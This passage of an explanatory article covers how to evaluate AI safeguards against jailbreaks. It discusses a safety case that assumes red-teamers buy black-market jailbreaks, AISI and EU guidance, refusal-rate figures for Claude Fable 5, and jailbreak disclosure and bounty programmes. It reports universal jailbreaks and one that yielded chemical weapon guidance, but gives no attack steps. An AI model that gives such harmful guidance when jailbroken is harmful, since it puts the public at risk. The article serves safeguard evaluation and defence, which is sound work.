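The safety case also requires red-teamers who are better, on average, than individual novices. That is enough for novices who work alone, but others can use a jailbreak found by the best of several thousand strangers. Clymer and colleagues therefore let red-teamers search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets after the release. This covers public and commercial jailbreaks, but not those that a small group keeps private.

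Allowing a month for repairs assumes that the developer notices the problem and that harm takes a long time. Companies can fix problems quickly once someone reports them. Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI fixed two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent within one business day after the US government's CAISI found them. But a month would be far too long if a jailbreak allowed large-scale harm within days, a case Clymer and colleagues leave for future work. Many cyberattacks may fit that case, since an attacker with a working exploit can use it the same day.

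Finally, the case covers only novices who follow one route to harm. The developer has to show separately that the model adds little risk in any other way, and the example relies on expert assessment for that. AI Frontiers cites a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. An organisation with trainers and money differs from a lone novice, so a developer would need a separate estimate for it.

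### Guidance from AISI and the EU

The safety case follows AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, which asks developers to state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop, list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether all this is sufficient. Accepted evidence includes tests on existing datasets, such as refusal tests, as well as red-teaming and automated attacks. AISI also wants outsiders to collect or review some of the evidence. However, developers derive the requirements from their own policies, so a developer with an undemanding policy could follow every step and still have weak safeguards.

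The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the models that pose the most serious risks. Companies that sign it agree to carry out a full risk assessment before they put such a model on the market, run lighter tests at set points, and monitor the model after release. Automated evaluations are enough for the lighter tests, so a refusal test could serve as one.

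In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the commitments most relevant to attackers concern change over time. Signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing how well their safeguards work. They must also review their whole safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think it inadequate, for example because safeguards "have become or are likely to become materially less effective". A universal jailbreak that spreads online would seem to qualify. The Code also recognises that the software around a model can affect its safeguards, which is a good reason to test attacks on the complete product. But each company sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the EU AI Act.

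### What refusal tests are still good for

Refusal tests are still the easiest way to catch regressions. If failures on a list of 6,000 prompts rise from 30 to 60 between two versions, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, and the developer can read all 60 replies in an afternoon.

Refusal tests can also screen for obvious failures. AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak, even for a kind of misuse the developer was guarding against. A list of plain requests can find such gaps before the developer pays experts to look for subtler ones. A high failure rate is enough to refute a claim of strong safeguards, so red-teaming can wait until the developer has fixed these failures.

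The refusal rate is still the right measure for people who ask openly and accept the answer. These may well include many of the people safeguards help most, such as someone who asks about self-harm in a crisis. A developer that neglected ordinary refusals to concentrate on expert attackers would also be making a mistake.

### One claim, rewritten

A reader of Anthropic's published figures on Claude Fable 5 could easily come away with the following claim, although Anthropic didn't make it:

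> Fable 5 refuses 97% of harmful requests, and 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak, so determined attackers can't misuse it.

The evidence supports a longer and weaker one:

In Anthropic's tests before the release on 9 June 2026, Fable 5 gave harmless replies to 96.94% (± 0.21) of single harmful requests from Anthropic's own list, sent through the API with no system prompt. This rate estimates how often the model responds harmlessly to people who make similar requests once. In cybersecurity tests, members of the public without API access spent about 1,000 hours attacking similar safeguards on an older model, Opus 4.8, and found two task-specific jailbreaks but no universal one. UK government experts who attacked Fable 5 itself got answers to single requests within a few hours and, after about two more days, had partial success on longer tasks. These results don't cover longer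 attacks or the safeguards that Anthropic introduced on 1 July.

The new version specifies which requests the average covers, and which type of attacker and budget each attack result applies to. It also leaves out "so", because the 96.94% doesn't support the statements about attackers. Someone could still use the attack results to argue that Fable 5 was safe enough to release, but they would also have to say what an attacker could do with the answers and how much risk is acceptable.

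### Evidence after release

The rewritten claim starts to go out of date as soon as people can use the model. Developers can keep it current by watching how people use the model, paying people who report jailbreaks, and listening to researchers who find them independently.

A developer can count only the misuse that its monitoring detects. It can get some idea of what it misses by having red-teamers use known jailbreaks on the live service and seeing how many its monitors flag. Jailbreaks for sale are also evidence, and the imaginary developer in the safety case buys them on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. If a working universal jailbreak costs $500, an estimate that evasion takes hundreds of hours doesn't apply to attackers who can afford to buy one.

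According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI said that the bounty programmes from OpenAI and Anthropic could help in the way that vulnerability reporting helps ordinary software. But Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined the policies of 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

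In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, wrote in AI Frontiers that, of the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies require researchers to apply for a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss even fixed jailbreaks without the company's consent. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Researchers who test a company's model also risk breaking its usage policy, and legal protections for security research may not cover them.

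Barton-Cooper had a personal reason to complain. In October 2025 he e-mailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. His account is one side of the story, and FAR.AI itself tests models for developers. Google says it has its policy because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because developers can block some whole classes of jailbreak with a few examples.

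Publishing a jailbreak before it is repaired could help attackers, so there is a good reason for secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and propose a limited embargo, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. Permanent secrecy, though, makes the absence of public reports much less informative. Suppose people find three universal jailbreaks in a month, and each independently has a 20% chance of becoming public. The chance that the public hears of none is 51% (0.8³). People outside the company could then truthfully say that they know of no universal jailbreak, but this would show very little about the model's resistance.

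Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. It doesn't pay, but anyone can submit without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar programmes for other subjects, and eventually an independent clearing house that grades reports and coordinates repairs. University researchers took a step towards this in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988.

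The proposed clearing house would publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long the developer takes to fix them. With those figures, outsiders could check two of the safety case's main inputs, the effort needed to evade the safeguards and the month allowed for repairs. Developers could publish the same statistics about their own models now without revealing how any jailbreak works.
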